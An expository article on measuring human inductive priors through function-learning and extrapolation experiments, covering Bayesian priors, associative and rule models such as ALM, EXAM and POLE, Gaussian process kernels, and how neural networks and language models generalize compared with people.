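# Measuring human inductive priors with function extrapolation and iterated learning, and testing neural networks the same way

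## Why data leave generalization open, and what a prior is

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favor one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. People and neural networks both have such biases and could not generalize without them. Cognitive scientists measure human biases by asking people to continue a function past the examples, extend a category to new objects, or take part in a transmission chain, where each person learns from the previous person's answers. Researchers now give neural networks the same tests, partly to find out whether a system that behaves like a person in familiar situations will also do so in unfamiliar ones.

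Function learning, which means learning from examples how one continuous quantity depends on another, shows the difficulty most plainly. Suppose a learner sees five examples, with inputs 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and each output equals its input. What is the output at 100? The obvious answer is 100, because the examples lie on the line y = x. But they lie just as exactly on a function that follows the line up to 70 and stays flat from there on, and that function gives 70. They also lie on

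y = x + c(x − 30)(x − 40)(x − 50)(x − 60)(x − 70)

for any number c, since the product is zero at all five inputs. With c = 0.0000001 this curve strays from the line by less than 0.04 anywhere between 30 and 70, too little to see on a graph, and yet at 100 it gives 125.2. Flip the sign of c and it gives 74.8.

Predicting at new inputs inside the range of the training inputs is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. (The training range of 30 to 70, with tests below 30 and above 70, comes from an experiment with people, and *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reproduces their answers beside a model's.) Strictly, the examples don't determine the values between them either, since the wave y = x + 10 sin(πx/10) passes through all five and gives 25 at an input of 35. One more example at 35 would rule out that wave. But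 no number of examples between 30 and 70 can determine the value at 100 unless the learner has already ruled out functions that change course after 70.

In the eighteenth century, Hume asked what could justify any conclusion that goes beyond past instances, which philosophers still call the problem of induction. The best-known related result in machine learning is the no-free-lunch theorem. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) counted errors only on inputs outside the training set, scored each answer as right or wrong, and proved that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first does better as on which the second does. This holds even if one algorithm deliberately picks the candidate that did worst on held-back data. Wolpert found that some differences between algorithms remain when errors are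 measured by squared distance. For instance, if every output from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a constant guess of 50 beats a constant guess of 100, but that advantage does not come from the examples.

The theorem gives every possible function equal weight, but functions in the world are not all equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all data drawn with equal weights have no pattern. At most about one random string of bits in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself, whereas real data sets compress well. A learner that favors simple patterns can therefore do much better than chance on real data, even though it has no advantage averaged over all functions. This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem shows learning is hopeless. It helps less with the prediction at 100, because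 the line and the line that goes flat are both very simple functions, and which of them counts as simpler depends partly on the language used to describe them.

A learner therefore needs something besides the data to choose between generalizations. In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias, in a passage Gordon and desJardins quote, as any basis for preferring one generalization to another "other than strict consistency with the instances." A learner with little bias, which considers as many functions as possible, can generalize poorly, as Griffiths shows in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*. He drew 100 samples of ten noisy points each from a quadratic curve and gave them to three learners, each of which took the best-fitting function from its own set. The learner restricted to straight lines made the same mistake nearly every time. The learner that could use any eighth-degree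 polynomial was about right on average, but its curves varied widely from sample to sample because they followed the noise. The learner restricted to quadratics did best.

With 100 points per sample instead of ten, the eighth-degree curves became about as steady as the quadratics, but the extra points fell in the same region where Griffiths measured the errors. Plentiful data can make up for the lack of a good bias in that region, but not in extrapolation, which by definition means predicting outside the region the data cover.

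### Bayes' rule with two functions

A prior is an inductive bias written as a probability distribution over hypotheses before the learner sees the data. Here a hypothesis h is one candidate function, and P(h) is its prior probability. The likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of the data d if h were the true function. The posterior P(h | d) is the probability of h after the learner has taken the data into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

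P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

The denominator P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses. It serves only to make the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Take just two hypotheses, the line y = x and the function that goes flat at 70, and a learner who gives them prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose also that each example reports the true output with probability 0.95 and a wrong one otherwise. The five examples between 30 and 70 then have a likelihood of 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, under the line. They have exactly the same likelihood under the flat function. The posterior probability of the line is

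(0.774 × 0.9) / (0.774 × 0.9 + 0.774 × 0.1) = 0.9

which is where the learner started. Five hundred more such examples would not move it. Wherever hypotheses agree, the likelihoods cancel and the prior comes through untouched.

The learner then sees an example from outside the range, with input 90 and output 70. If a wrong report always gives the other function's value, this example has probability 0.05 under the line and 0.95 under the flat function. The posterior probability of the line drops to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32, so the learner now prefers the flat function. A learner who started with a probability of 0.98 for the line would end up at 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.019), or about 0.72, and still prefer the line. A second example like this would lower that probability to 0.12, and this learner would then prefer the flat function too.

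The arithmetic follows an example in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), where the two hypotheses are languages. Griffiths and Kalish use the example to argue that a prior is best understood as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. After one contrary example, the favored hypothesis stays ahead only if the error rate is larger than the prior probability of its rival. The two learners react differently because the error rate of 0.05 is larger than one learner's prior for the rival (0.02) but smaller than the other's (0.1).

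Restricting a learner to straight lines gives every other function a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. A less strict prior allows other functions but makes some of them improbable. In Griffiths's version, the learner may use any eighth-degree polynomial, but the prior for the coefficient of xᵏ is a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation αβᵏ. When β is below 1, the bell curve narrows with each higher power of x, so strongly bent functions start out improbable, though enough data can still establish one.

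A learner still has to choose an answer based on the posterior. If the two functions have posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a learner who averages their predictions for an input of 100, weighted by those probabilities, says 97, while a learner who always goes with the more probable function says 100. The two learners share a prior but give different answers, so anyone inferring priors from answers has to assume something about how learners choose answers from their posteriors.

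### What goes into a prior

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean every factor that affects how easily a learner comes to entertain a hypothesis, and they are explicit that it need not be innate, or even a belief. These factors may include innate constraints, experience from other domains, limits on working memory, and the biases of a general-purpose learning method. For example, someone who has spent a lifetime paying more for heavier parcels will readily accept a rising line, and so will someone who can't keep five separate examples in mind and remembers only a line.

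Griffiths and Kalish offer Bayes' rule as an analysis of the problem a learner faces, and they leave open what mental process the learner uses. The learner doesn't have to calculate with the rule, as long as their behavior comes close to what it prescribes.

This broad definition complicates comparisons between people and machines. A prior measured in an experiment is specific to the kind of learner and the task, and it may combine influences that would not occur together in other settings. If part of the human preference for straight lines came from limited memory, we would have no particular reason to expect that part in a network that has access to all the examples at once. The preference might also be weaker in people who could take notes.

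### Three questions to put to a network

"What does the network expect at 100?" sounds like one question, and there are at least three experiments that could pass for an answer.

One way to test a network is to start with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), train it on examples between 30 and 70, and read off its output at 100. The result reflects the network's training bias, which is the inductive bias of its architecture and training procedure and exists before any data arrive. Goldblum and colleagues found that even randomly initialized language models favor continuations that make a number sequence simple, and that GPT-3, a trained model from 2020, did so reliably.

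Another is to put the five examples in the prompt of a language model that has finished its training. Its weights stay fixed, so any adaptation is in-context learning. The expectations that the trained model brings to the examples are its in-context prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, describe a model that has to estimate how long a man will live from his current age. The prompt gives the age, but the model's background knowledge about human lifespans has to come from its fixed weights. They set out to measure that knowledge.

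A single model can generalize very differently from the same facts depending on whether it is fine-tuned on them (trained further so that its weights change) or given them in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence facts about invented celebrities, with the name first and the description second, and then tested whether it could get from the description back to the name. When they fine-tuned the model on the facts, its accuracy on the reversed questions was close to zero. When they put the same facts in the prompt, its accuracy was nearly perfect. The gap was smaller with other materials, and the fine-tuned model got some reversals right when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

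*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared which strings the two modes made probable when 18 models learned artificial grammars. The modes agreed fairly well when both had only partly learned a grammar, but agreed less as more examples improved their command of it. Fine-tuning begins from weights shaped by earlier training, so neither study isolates training bias in the pure sense. Both do show that how a model generalizes from examples depends on whether the examples are used to update its weights or placed in its context.

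Training produces a model's in-context priors, and more training can change them. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) measured these priors with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. They found that further training on smooth functions shifted a model's in-context predictions toward smooth functions.

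The remaining experiment is to ask the model what a person would answer. A model could extrapolate one way itself and still correctly predict that people extrapolate another way. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions with people's actual decisions on thousands of choices between gambles. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble with the highest expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices.

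When the researchers asked GPT-4o to decide for itself, its choices followed the same rule almost as closely, at 0.90. The model's predictions about people thus looked much like its own behavior, and neither matched what people actually chose. Stronger models have since replaced these 2024 ones, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current systems. Studies of current systems still need to state whether they asked the model to predict people's choices or to make its own.

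This matters most for an imitator, a model trained to reproduce what people do or write. Suppose an imitator is trained on people's answers for inputs between 30 and 70 and reproduces them perfectly. The line, the function that goes flat and the curve that shoots up to 125 would all have done the same. At 100 the imitator is off-distribution, on inputs unlike those in its training data. People's answers there depend on human priors, while the imitator's depend on its training bias and on whatever else its data taught it about people. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the general point for both humans and AI that the data are consistent with many solutions, so inductive biases have to select one. A perfect score inside the range is weak evidence that people and the imitator select the same one. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) draws a similar lesson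 from consumer-style choices, where agreement between people's and models' decisions did not by itself establish that the same mechanism produced them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. Then they fine-tuned it on a small set of examples of the gravitational forces on those planets. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed little help to predict the forces. Its predictions were poor, and they implied different laws of gravity depending on which slice of the data the researchers used. The experiment changed the task more than the inputs, so the parallel with an imitator at 100 is loose, but it does show that a network can predict accurately and still generalize wrongly. What, then, decides whether an imitator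 that matches people on the inputs its training covered also matches them on the rest?

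## How people extrapolate functions beyond the range they were trained on

Experiments since the 1960s have found that people tend strongly to expect straight lines outside the training range, especially rising ones. But people who agree almost perfectly inside the range can disagree widely outside it. A model built to imitate them therefore has no single target there, and a few dozen volunteers may not be enough to describe how people extrapolate.

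### The standard experiment

In a function-learning experiment, a participant sees one quantity, as a number or as the length of a bar, predicts another, and then sees the correct answer. After a few hundred trials, the feedback stops and the participant makes predictions for new inputs from inside and outside the training range. Participants usually see one pair at a time and never a graph, so they have to discover that the pairs lie on a curve.

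DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, ran a classic extrapolation experiment with 108 students. A bar marked from 0 to 100 showed the dose of an unknown substance, and a longer bar marked from 0 to 250 showed the level of arousal it caused. On each trial the computer filled in a dose, the student used the arrow keys to fill in a predicted level, and a third bar showed the actual level. All 200 training doses lay between 30 and 70. The test had 15 new doses inside that range, 15 below it and 15 above it. Nobody had told the students to expect new doses.

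Each student learned one of three functions. One was the line y = 2.2x + 30. Another, which the researchers call exponential, climbs steeply at first and levels off toward 200. The third was the quadratic y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, an arch with its peak at 50. Students saw either 8 different doses 25 times each, 20 doses 10 times each, or 50 doses 4 times each. The number of doses had no reliable effect on learning or on the test, though the researchers had thought that students with few doses might memorize them and that students with many might look for a rule.

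By the end of training, the students' average error was 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale, and it was 3.2 on new doses inside the training range. Outside that range, students generally continued in the right direction and gave answers far beyond any output they had seen. But their answers were consistently too low at both ends of the line and too high at both ends of the exponential curve and the arch.

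Extrapolating in straight lines would produce the errors on the two curves. Both curves bend downward, so a line that continues either of them from the edge of the training range runs above it. On the arch, a line with the slope the function has at a dose of 70 gives 80 at a dose of 99, where the arch has fallen to about 10. The students' average prediction was 81 at the high extreme and 63 at the low one, excluding the seven who did not extrapolate at one or both ends. For a function that bends upward, straight lines should give predictions that are too low. Consistent with this, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, reports that people grossly underestimate exponential growth, whether they see it as numbers or as a graph, and that the error is considerably smaller with decreasing functions.

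DeLosh and colleagues repeated the experiment on the arch-shaped function with 24 other students, who read that the bars showed a plant hormone and plant height. The instructions told them to learn each pair and did not mention any relation between the bars. These students extrapolated in nearly the same way as the first group.

The errors on the line need another explanation, because continuing it straight would have given the correct answers. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, summarize Kwantes and Neal (2006) as finding that people tend toward functions with a positive slope and an intercept of zero. That fits the errors at the low end of the line. At a dose of 1 the correct answer is 32, and someone who expects a dose of zero to have no effect will guess lower. It does not fit the errors at the high end, because a line from zero through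 the last trained output (184, at a dose of 70) would reach 260 at a dose of 99, where the correct answer is 248.

### Which functions people find easy

How quickly people learn a function is also evidence about their prior. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues brought together three decades of such results in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*.

People learn a continuous function faster than they learn the same inputs and outputs paired erratically. In Carroll's 1963 experiment, the average error was 0.03 on a line and 0.94 on a scrambled version of it. People also learn rising lines much faster than falling ones. Naylor and Clark showed this in 1968 with noisy lines of slope 0.8 and −0.8, matched so that both groups saw the same spread of inputs and outputs. Carroll, Brehmer and several others found that rising lines are easier to learn than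 rising curves, and that functions that only rise or only fall are easier than functions that change direction.

Functions that change direction repeatedly are the hardest. Busemeyer and colleagues based this on a single experiment by Eunhee Byun, but the difference was large. The average error, as reproduced by Lucas and colleagues, was 0.68 on a cyclic function, compared with 0.28 on a quadratic and 0.18 on a line. Lines are easier than curves, but what counts as a line depends on the scale. Koh and Meyer found the advantage for lines only when they measured both quantities logarithmically.

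Two other findings suggest that the order of difficulty reflects people's expectations. When people with a neutral cover story start learning an S-shaped function, their earliest answers follow a straight line more closely than any curve. Brehmer also asked people in 1974 how probable various kinds of relationship were, and their judgments matched the order of difficulty.

Expectations about functions may explain only part of this order. Busemeyer and colleagues simulated the experiments with a simple network (described below) that could start with or without prior knowledge. Without prior knowledge, the network still made fewer errors on a line than on a quadratic, because each example also changed its answers at neighboring inputs. But it learned falling lines exactly as fast as rising ones. To reproduce the human preference for rising lines, the researchers had to give the network the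 function y = x before training. Under Griffiths and Kalish's broad definition, the prior includes both the effect of each example on neighboring inputs and the starting function, though only the starting function resembles a belief.

### Rules, associations and straight lines

The earliest models assumed that people learn an explicit rule, usually a polynomial:

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + … + bₚxᵖ

In Brehmer's version, learners try a straight line first, then a quadratic, then a cubic. DeLosh and colleagues gave the model a standard procedure for adjusting the coefficients after each trial and used the lowest power that matched the students' accuracy at the end of training. That power was 1 for the line and 2 for the arch, so the model, unlike the students, extrapolated both perfectly. No power from 1 to 10 produced the students' pattern of errors. Koh and Meyer's variant, which fits a polynomial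 to the logarithms of both quantities, made errors, but some were in the wrong direction. Its predictions were too high on the line above 70 and too low on the arch below 30.

The opposite approach does without rules. The associative-learning model, or ALM, is the network that Busemeyer and colleagues used, and they adapted it from a successful model of how people learn categories. It has a row of input nodes, each standing for one input value Xᵢ, and a row of output nodes, each standing for one output value Yⱼ. An input x activates the nodes near it most strongly:

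aᵢ(x) = exp(−γ(x − Xᵢ)²)

The larger γ is, the faster activation falls off with distance. Activation then passes to the output nodes through connections with weights wⱼᵢ, and the average response m(x) is the mean of the output values, weighted by how active their nodes are:

oⱼ(x) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ(x)

m(x) = Σⱼ Yⱼ oⱼ(x) / Σⱼ oⱼ(x)

When the correct answer z appears, it activates the output nodes near z, giving node j an activation of fⱼ(z). The weight from input node i to output node j then changes by α[fⱼ(z) − oⱼ(x)]aᵢ(x), where α is the learning rate. Weights from input nodes far from x therefore hardly change.

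The five examples from the previous section, with inputs 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 and outputs equal to the inputs, show that ALM interpolates well but extrapolates poorly. For simplicity, suppose that it has one input node per example, that training has connected each node only to its own output, and that γ is 0.01. At an input of 65, the nodes for 60 and 70 each have an activation of 0.78, the node for 50 has 0.11, and the others have almost none. The weighted average is 64.0, close to the correct 65. At an input of 100, the node for 70 has an activation of only e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, but this is still about a thousand times the activation of the node for 60, which is e⁻¹⁶. Since only the proportions matter, the response is 69.99. This simplified ALM can never give more than 70, however large the input. The full model can go slightly further, but DeLosh and colleagues found no value of γ that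 made it extrapolate anything like the students did.

Their own proposal, the extrapolation-association model or EXAM, learns in the same way as ALM and differs in how it responds. It matches a new input x to one of the training inputs Xᵢ, usually the nearest, retrieves the outputs it has learned for Xᵢ and its neighbors, and continues along the slope between them:

y = m(Xᵢ) + (x − Xᵢ) × [m(Xᵢ₊₁) − m(Xᵢ₋₁)] / [Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₁]

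At the edge of the training range, Xᵢ replaces the missing neighbor. For an input of 100, EXAM retrieves 70 for the nearest example and 60 for the one before it, and responds with 70 + 30 × (70 − 60)/(70 − 60) = 100. The other model has stored the same associations and gives nearly the same answers as EXAM between 30 and 70, but it responds to an input of 100 with 70.

EXAM can also explain the low answers on the line. Its responses start at zero and rise toward the correct values during training, but they rise more slowly for the outermost examples, which have neighbors on only one side to reinforce them. If the response at 70 has reached only 68, the slope at that edge is 0.8, and at 100 the model gives 68 + 0.8 × 30 = 92. If the response at 30 also falls short by 2, the slope at the lower edge is 1.2, and at 10 the model gives 28 − 1.2 × 20 = 4. Both answers are too low. By the same arithmetic,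 the answers are too low at both ends of a falling line, as DeLosh found in another study. On this account, the errors come from incomplete learning at the edges and are not evidence of what people expect.

| | Line | Exponential curve | Arch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | too low at both ends | too high at both ends | too high at both ends |
| Polynomial rule | correct | correct below 30, too high above 70 | correct |
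| ALM | too high below 30, too low above 70 | too high below 30, too low above 70 | too high at both ends |
| EXAM | too low, with a poorer fit below 30 | too high at both ends | too high at both ends |

EXAM's success is impressive because the researchers set its parameters from the last 50 training trials, without using the test data. However, they set the parameters separately for each function. With one setting for all three, EXAM still reproduced the errors on the two curves but continued the line straight. Its ability to reproduce the errors on the line therefore depends on setting the parameters separately, and at the low end, where EXAM does worst, Kwantes and Neal's pull toward zero remains a good alternative.

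Prior knowledge of specific outputs is a poorer explanation. Busemeyer and colleagues started ALM with y = x and then trained it on the line the students had learned. Outside the training range, where training had barely changed the connections, its answers slid back toward y = x. At the top of the scale, this meant that its answers fell toward 100, although the last trained outputs were above 180, while the students' answers kept climbing. People's prior knowledge looks more like an expectation about the shape of the function than a default output for each input.

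Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke proposed POLE in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004). In this model, the learner has a set of "experts," each a line y = aₖ + bₖx, and learns which line to use for which inputs. At a new input, the learner applies the line that belongs to the most similar training inputs. POLE and EXAM would both give 100 for the five examples above, but EXAM calculates a slope from remembered examples when it needs one, while POLE stores whole lines and can keep several that contradict one another.

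People seem to hold such contradictory lines. In an earlier firefighting task by Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang, participants predicted how fast a fire would spread and learned two different relationships, depending on whether the fire was labeled an ordinary fire or a "back burn" set to contain one. According to Lucas and colleagues, people's answers in the three experiments behind POLE followed several overlapping lines even without such labels, and even when a single curve would have explained the training data. When this happens, the average answer can fall between the lines, where hardly anyone answered.

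Lucas and colleagues argue that rule-based and similarity-based explanations of function learning are compatible, because a learner based on Gaussian processes can be described either way.

### Three ways to continue a V

Averages also hid individual differences in the experiment by DeLosh and colleagues. Of the 36 students who learned the arch, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end, and two at neither end. Those two gave long runs of almost identical answers, all of them outputs from training, much as ALM would. These differences had not appeared during training or interpolation.

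McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, proposed that some people are exemplar learners, who focus on the individual examples and their answers, and others are rule learners, who try to work out the pattern behind them. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained people near the bottom of a V-shaped function and then tested them further up its arms.

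Herzog and Goldwater (2025) used the same task online in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*. Participants predicted how much of one invented chemical a Martian organism would release after absorbing another. For an input x, the output was 229.2 − 2.197x below 100 and −210 + 2.197x above 100. Training inputs lay between 80 and 120, and test inputs ranged from 50 to 150.

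For a test input of 60, someone who extends the V answers 97, and someone who repeats the output of the nearest example answers about 51. The examples also fit a zigzag that changes direction every 20 units, and someone who continues it answers about 10. Of the 71 people who learned the training examples well enough to be included, 16 extended the V and 12 continued the zigzag. The other 43 fitted neither pattern, and their answers were fairly flat on average. Herzog and Goldwater counted them as exemplar learners.

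The task's results do not fully support these labels. Both arms of the V are straight, so a person who memorized the examples and then applied EXAM's rule would also say 97 and would count as a rule learner. The task therefore separates people who extrapolate from people who don't, which is not quite the same as separating rule learners from memorizers. The proportions also depend heavily on the experiment. Two of 36 students gave flat answers on the arch, as did most of the online participants on the V, and the two studies differed in their functions, displays and participants.

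Still, these differences persist to some extent across tasks. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues found that people's extrapolation predicted how they later generalized categories. Herzog and Goldwater compared the V task with four other tests of whether people go by rules or by surface features. People who extrapolated tended to go by rules in three of the four, with modest correlations of 0.31 to 0.40. McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Student Learning*, found a similar pattern in university chemistry and biology courses. Students whom the function task had classed as exemplar learners did as well as the others on exam questions resembling those from class, but worse on questions that required them to generalize.

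It is unclear whether limited memory explains the difference. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues found that people with a larger working memory were more likely to be rule learners. Herzog and Goldwater found practically no correlation (0.03) between working memory and strategy, though their sample of 96 was small for ruling out a weak one.

### One human prior or several

The prior that an experiment measures also depends on what the quantities are called. People expect quality to rise with price, and a patient's activity to fall as the dose of a sedative rises. Busemeyer and colleagues report that labels that match the function speed up learning and misleading labels slow it down, though people eventually learn the function either way. These expectations last longer outside the training range. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*,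 Byun found it striking that people fell back on prior knowledge when extrapolating, even after learning the training function. Bayes' rule predicts this wherever the examples fit several functions equally well. People still have a prior when the labels are neutral, probably a more general expectation that the function is a rising line.

Periodic functions show that ease of learning and extrapolation can suggest different priors. People learn waves slowly, which suggests that they consider them very improbable. Yet when people were free to choose how to continue the V, almost as many turned it into a zigzag as extended it. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, also cite an experiment by Bott and Heit in which participants extrapolated periodic functions surprisingly well. That experiment alternated several times between learning and extrapolation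 instead of testing extrapolation only at the end. People evidently give periodic functions some prior probability, though it may be low.

Said and Fischer's experiments raise a problem for inferring priors directly from people's answers. Said and Fischer showed 511 people the first part of a curve on which the number of bacteria falls faster and faster, then asked them to type in the next five values and to pick the right graph from six. Fewer than 20% of the extrapolations followed the curve. But among people who had continued the first curve in a straight line, 67% picked a graph with the correct shape, twice the rate expected from guessing. Many of them apparently knew that the function was curved but still typed in values that fell on a straight line.

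The method may explain part of this result, because the graphs included the training range and people could have compared them with values they remembered. Said and Fischer therefore asked other people to draw the continuation on a grid. About half of them drew a suitable curve, compared with 19% of the people who typed numbers. The size of that gap depends on the scoring, because the share of suitable drawings for the first curve fell to 20% when the researchers required each slope to be steeper than the last.

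People could share a prior and still give different answers if each settled on one of several plausible functions roughly at random. But the same person's answers should then vary from one occasion to the next, and the modest consistency across tasks suggests that some of the variation comes from stable differences between people. In either case, the average answer is a poor summary. If everyone in Herzog and Goldwater's study had followed their group's pattern exactly, the average at an input of 60 would have been 54. A network that gave 54 would match the average, but its answer would be far from that of everyone who had extended the V or continued the zigzag.

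## Inferring people's priors from the curves they draw and choose

The spread in people's answers is evidence about their prior, and averaging the answers discards it. Suppose many people continue the same curve, and those who answer high at an input of 80 also tend to answer high at 100. They probably expect the function's values at those inputs to be related, and researchers can try to infer a prior over whole functions from such patterns. Studies of this kind consistently find that people favor smooth, simple curves but will also continue waves and steps. They are weaker as measurements of a prior, because the inference relies on strong assumptions about how people choose their answers and how similar people are to one another.

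### Gaussian processes and kernels

Most of these studies describe the prior as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. It has a mean, which gives the expected value at each input before any data arrive, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance of the values at x and x′, or how strongly they vary together.

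Suppose the mean is zero everywhere and a learner has seen one exact example, with input x₁ and output y₁. The prediction at a new input x is then

m(x) = y₁ × k(x, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁)

The simplest linear kernel is k(x, x′) = xx′. It comes from assuming that the function is y = bx and that the slope b follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, since the average of bx × bx′ is then xx′. After one example with input and output both 70, the prediction at 100 is 70 × 7,000/4,900, or 100. A squared exponential kernel, also known as a radial basis kernel, depends only on the distance between the inputs:

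k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation weakens with distance. If ℓ is 20 in the same example, the prediction at 100 is only 22.7.

With several examples, the calculation also has to allow for how the examples relate to one another:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here K contains the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs, and k(x) contains its value for the new input x paired with each training input. The training outputs are in y, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The product is a weighted sum, α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …, in which each training example's contribution depends on its similarity to x, as measured by the kernel.

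Matérn kernels allow rougher functions. A common one is (1 + √3d/ℓ) exp(−√3d/ℓ), where d is the distance between the inputs. The table shows what this kernel and the other two predict from the five examples used earlier, with inputs from 30 to 70 and outputs equal to the inputs. The predictions use a mean of zero, a length scale of 20 and almost no noise, and the linear kernel here also includes an intercept.

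| Kernel | At 65 | At 80 | At 100 | At 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 65 | 80 | 100 | 130 |
| Squared exponential | 65.3 | 73.0 | 39.9 | 2.0 |
| Matérn | 66.7 | 54.0 | 18.2 | 2.3 |

All three kernels interpolate reasonably well, but only the linear kernel keeps extending the trend beyond the data. Predictions from the other two return to the prior mean, which is zero here. Functions under the squared exponential kernel are so smooth that a trend persists for a while, and the prediction still rises a little after 70. Under the Matérn kernel the slope can change abruptly, so the trend has less influence on the prediction, which drops sooner. A longer length scale would postpone the drop in both cases.

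The prediction also depends on the mean. If the mean had been the line y = x instead of zero, the examples would have matched the learner's expectations exactly. All three kernels would then have given 100, so an answer of 100 is compatible with very different kernels.

### Rules and similarity in one prior

Gaussian processes also settle part of the argument over whether people learn functions as rules or by comparing inputs. In 2009, Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues pointed out in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. If a learner's rule is a weighted sum of simple functions and the weights have a bell-curve prior, some kernel gives the same predictions, as with y = bx and xx′ above. Conversely, any kernel can be written as a weighted sum of simple functions, though it may take infinitely many.

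They then proposed a prior that mixes four kinds of function: rising lines, falling lines, quadratics, and other smooth curves with a squared exponential kernel. The model works out how probable each kind is given the examples and predicts accordingly. The researchers set the prior probabilities to 0.5, 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01, in that order, to reflect how hard people find each kind to learn. In the 2015 version, Lucas and colleagues changed the proportions to 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, which gives rising lines about 88% of the prior probability. They took the 8 to 1 ratio from an experiment with chains of learners.

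Both mixtures extrapolate somewhat like people, but that is weak evidence for these particular numbers. On the arch from the experiment by DeLosh and colleagues, the correlation with people's average extrapolations was 0.88 for the 2009 mixture and only 0.51 for the 2015 one. In the 2015 tests, a squared exponential kernel alone, which has no special preference for lines, reached 0.92. Correlation is also a lenient measure because it ignores errors in overall height and steepness. Even a prior that allowed only straight lines scored 0.97 on the exponential curve.

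Lucas and colleagues raised the figure for the arch to 0.96 by letting different examples belong to different relationships, each with its own function. An example that follows N others starts a new relationship with probability α/(N + α), and otherwise tends to join one that already has many examples. With α = 1, the tenth example has a one in ten chance of starting a new relationship. The model could then also reproduce the responses of people who follow several overlapping lines. EXAM did as well on the arch, but DeLosh and colleagues had tuned two parameters separately for each function, while Lucas and colleagues used one setting for all of them.

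The mixture has no periodic kernel, so unlike people, it cannot learn waves. Lucas and colleagues also acknowledge that fitting parameters to the data supports only coarse conclusions about which priors are plausible.

### The human kernel

Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, tried to learn the kernel from people's answers instead of proposing one and checking how well it fits. A single curve gives little information about which values vary together, because it is only one draw from the distribution. They therefore had many people continue the same curve and treated each continuation as a separate draw.

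For example, suppose three people answer 75, 80 and 85 at an input of 80, and 90, 100 and 110 at an input of 100. Their answers differ from the averages by −5, 0 and 5 at the first input and by −10, 0 and 10 at the second. Multiplying each person's two differences and averaging the products gives an estimated covariance of about 33. Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives the full covariance matrix.

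That matrix describes what people expect after seeing the curve, so it mixes their prior with the data. To separate the two, the researchers chose a flexible formula for the kernel and looked for the parameters that made all the continuations together most probable, given the points people had seen:

p(curve 1 | points, kernel) × p(curve 2 | points, kernel) × …

The formula was a spectral mixture, a sum of cosine waves that fade with distance. It can approximate a wide range of kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs.

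Wilson and colleagues first checked the method on simulated answers. They generated 20 points with a squared exponential kernel and continued them using a Gaussian process with a different kernel. From a single continuation, the method recovered the rapid variation but missed the slow variation. With more continuations, it converged on the kernel used for the continuations.

They then asked 20 people online to continue five functions drawn from a kernel with strong long-range correlations, and showed them the first function again at the end. The second time, people's continuations varied less, and the kernel recovered from them was closer to the true one. It still overstated the long-range correlations, perhaps because people strongly expect distant values to be related. Another ten people saw functions that combined waves with linear trends. Over the series, they seemed to expect linear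 trends more, and their continuations became more alike. If a few curves can change the recovered kernel this much, an experiment measures the prior people have at that moment, including what they learned from earlier trials.

Wilson and colleagues also asked 40 people to continue a sawtooth and a staircase. Standard kernels model such functions poorly because the functions jump suddenly. A Gaussian process with a spectral mixture kernel, fitted to the visible part of the sawtooth, soon returned to its mean, while one group of people continued the teeth. For the staircase, the researchers separated the continuations that looked reasonable to them from the rest. The reasonable ones had taken between 50 and 200 seconds and varied by no more than 3 units.

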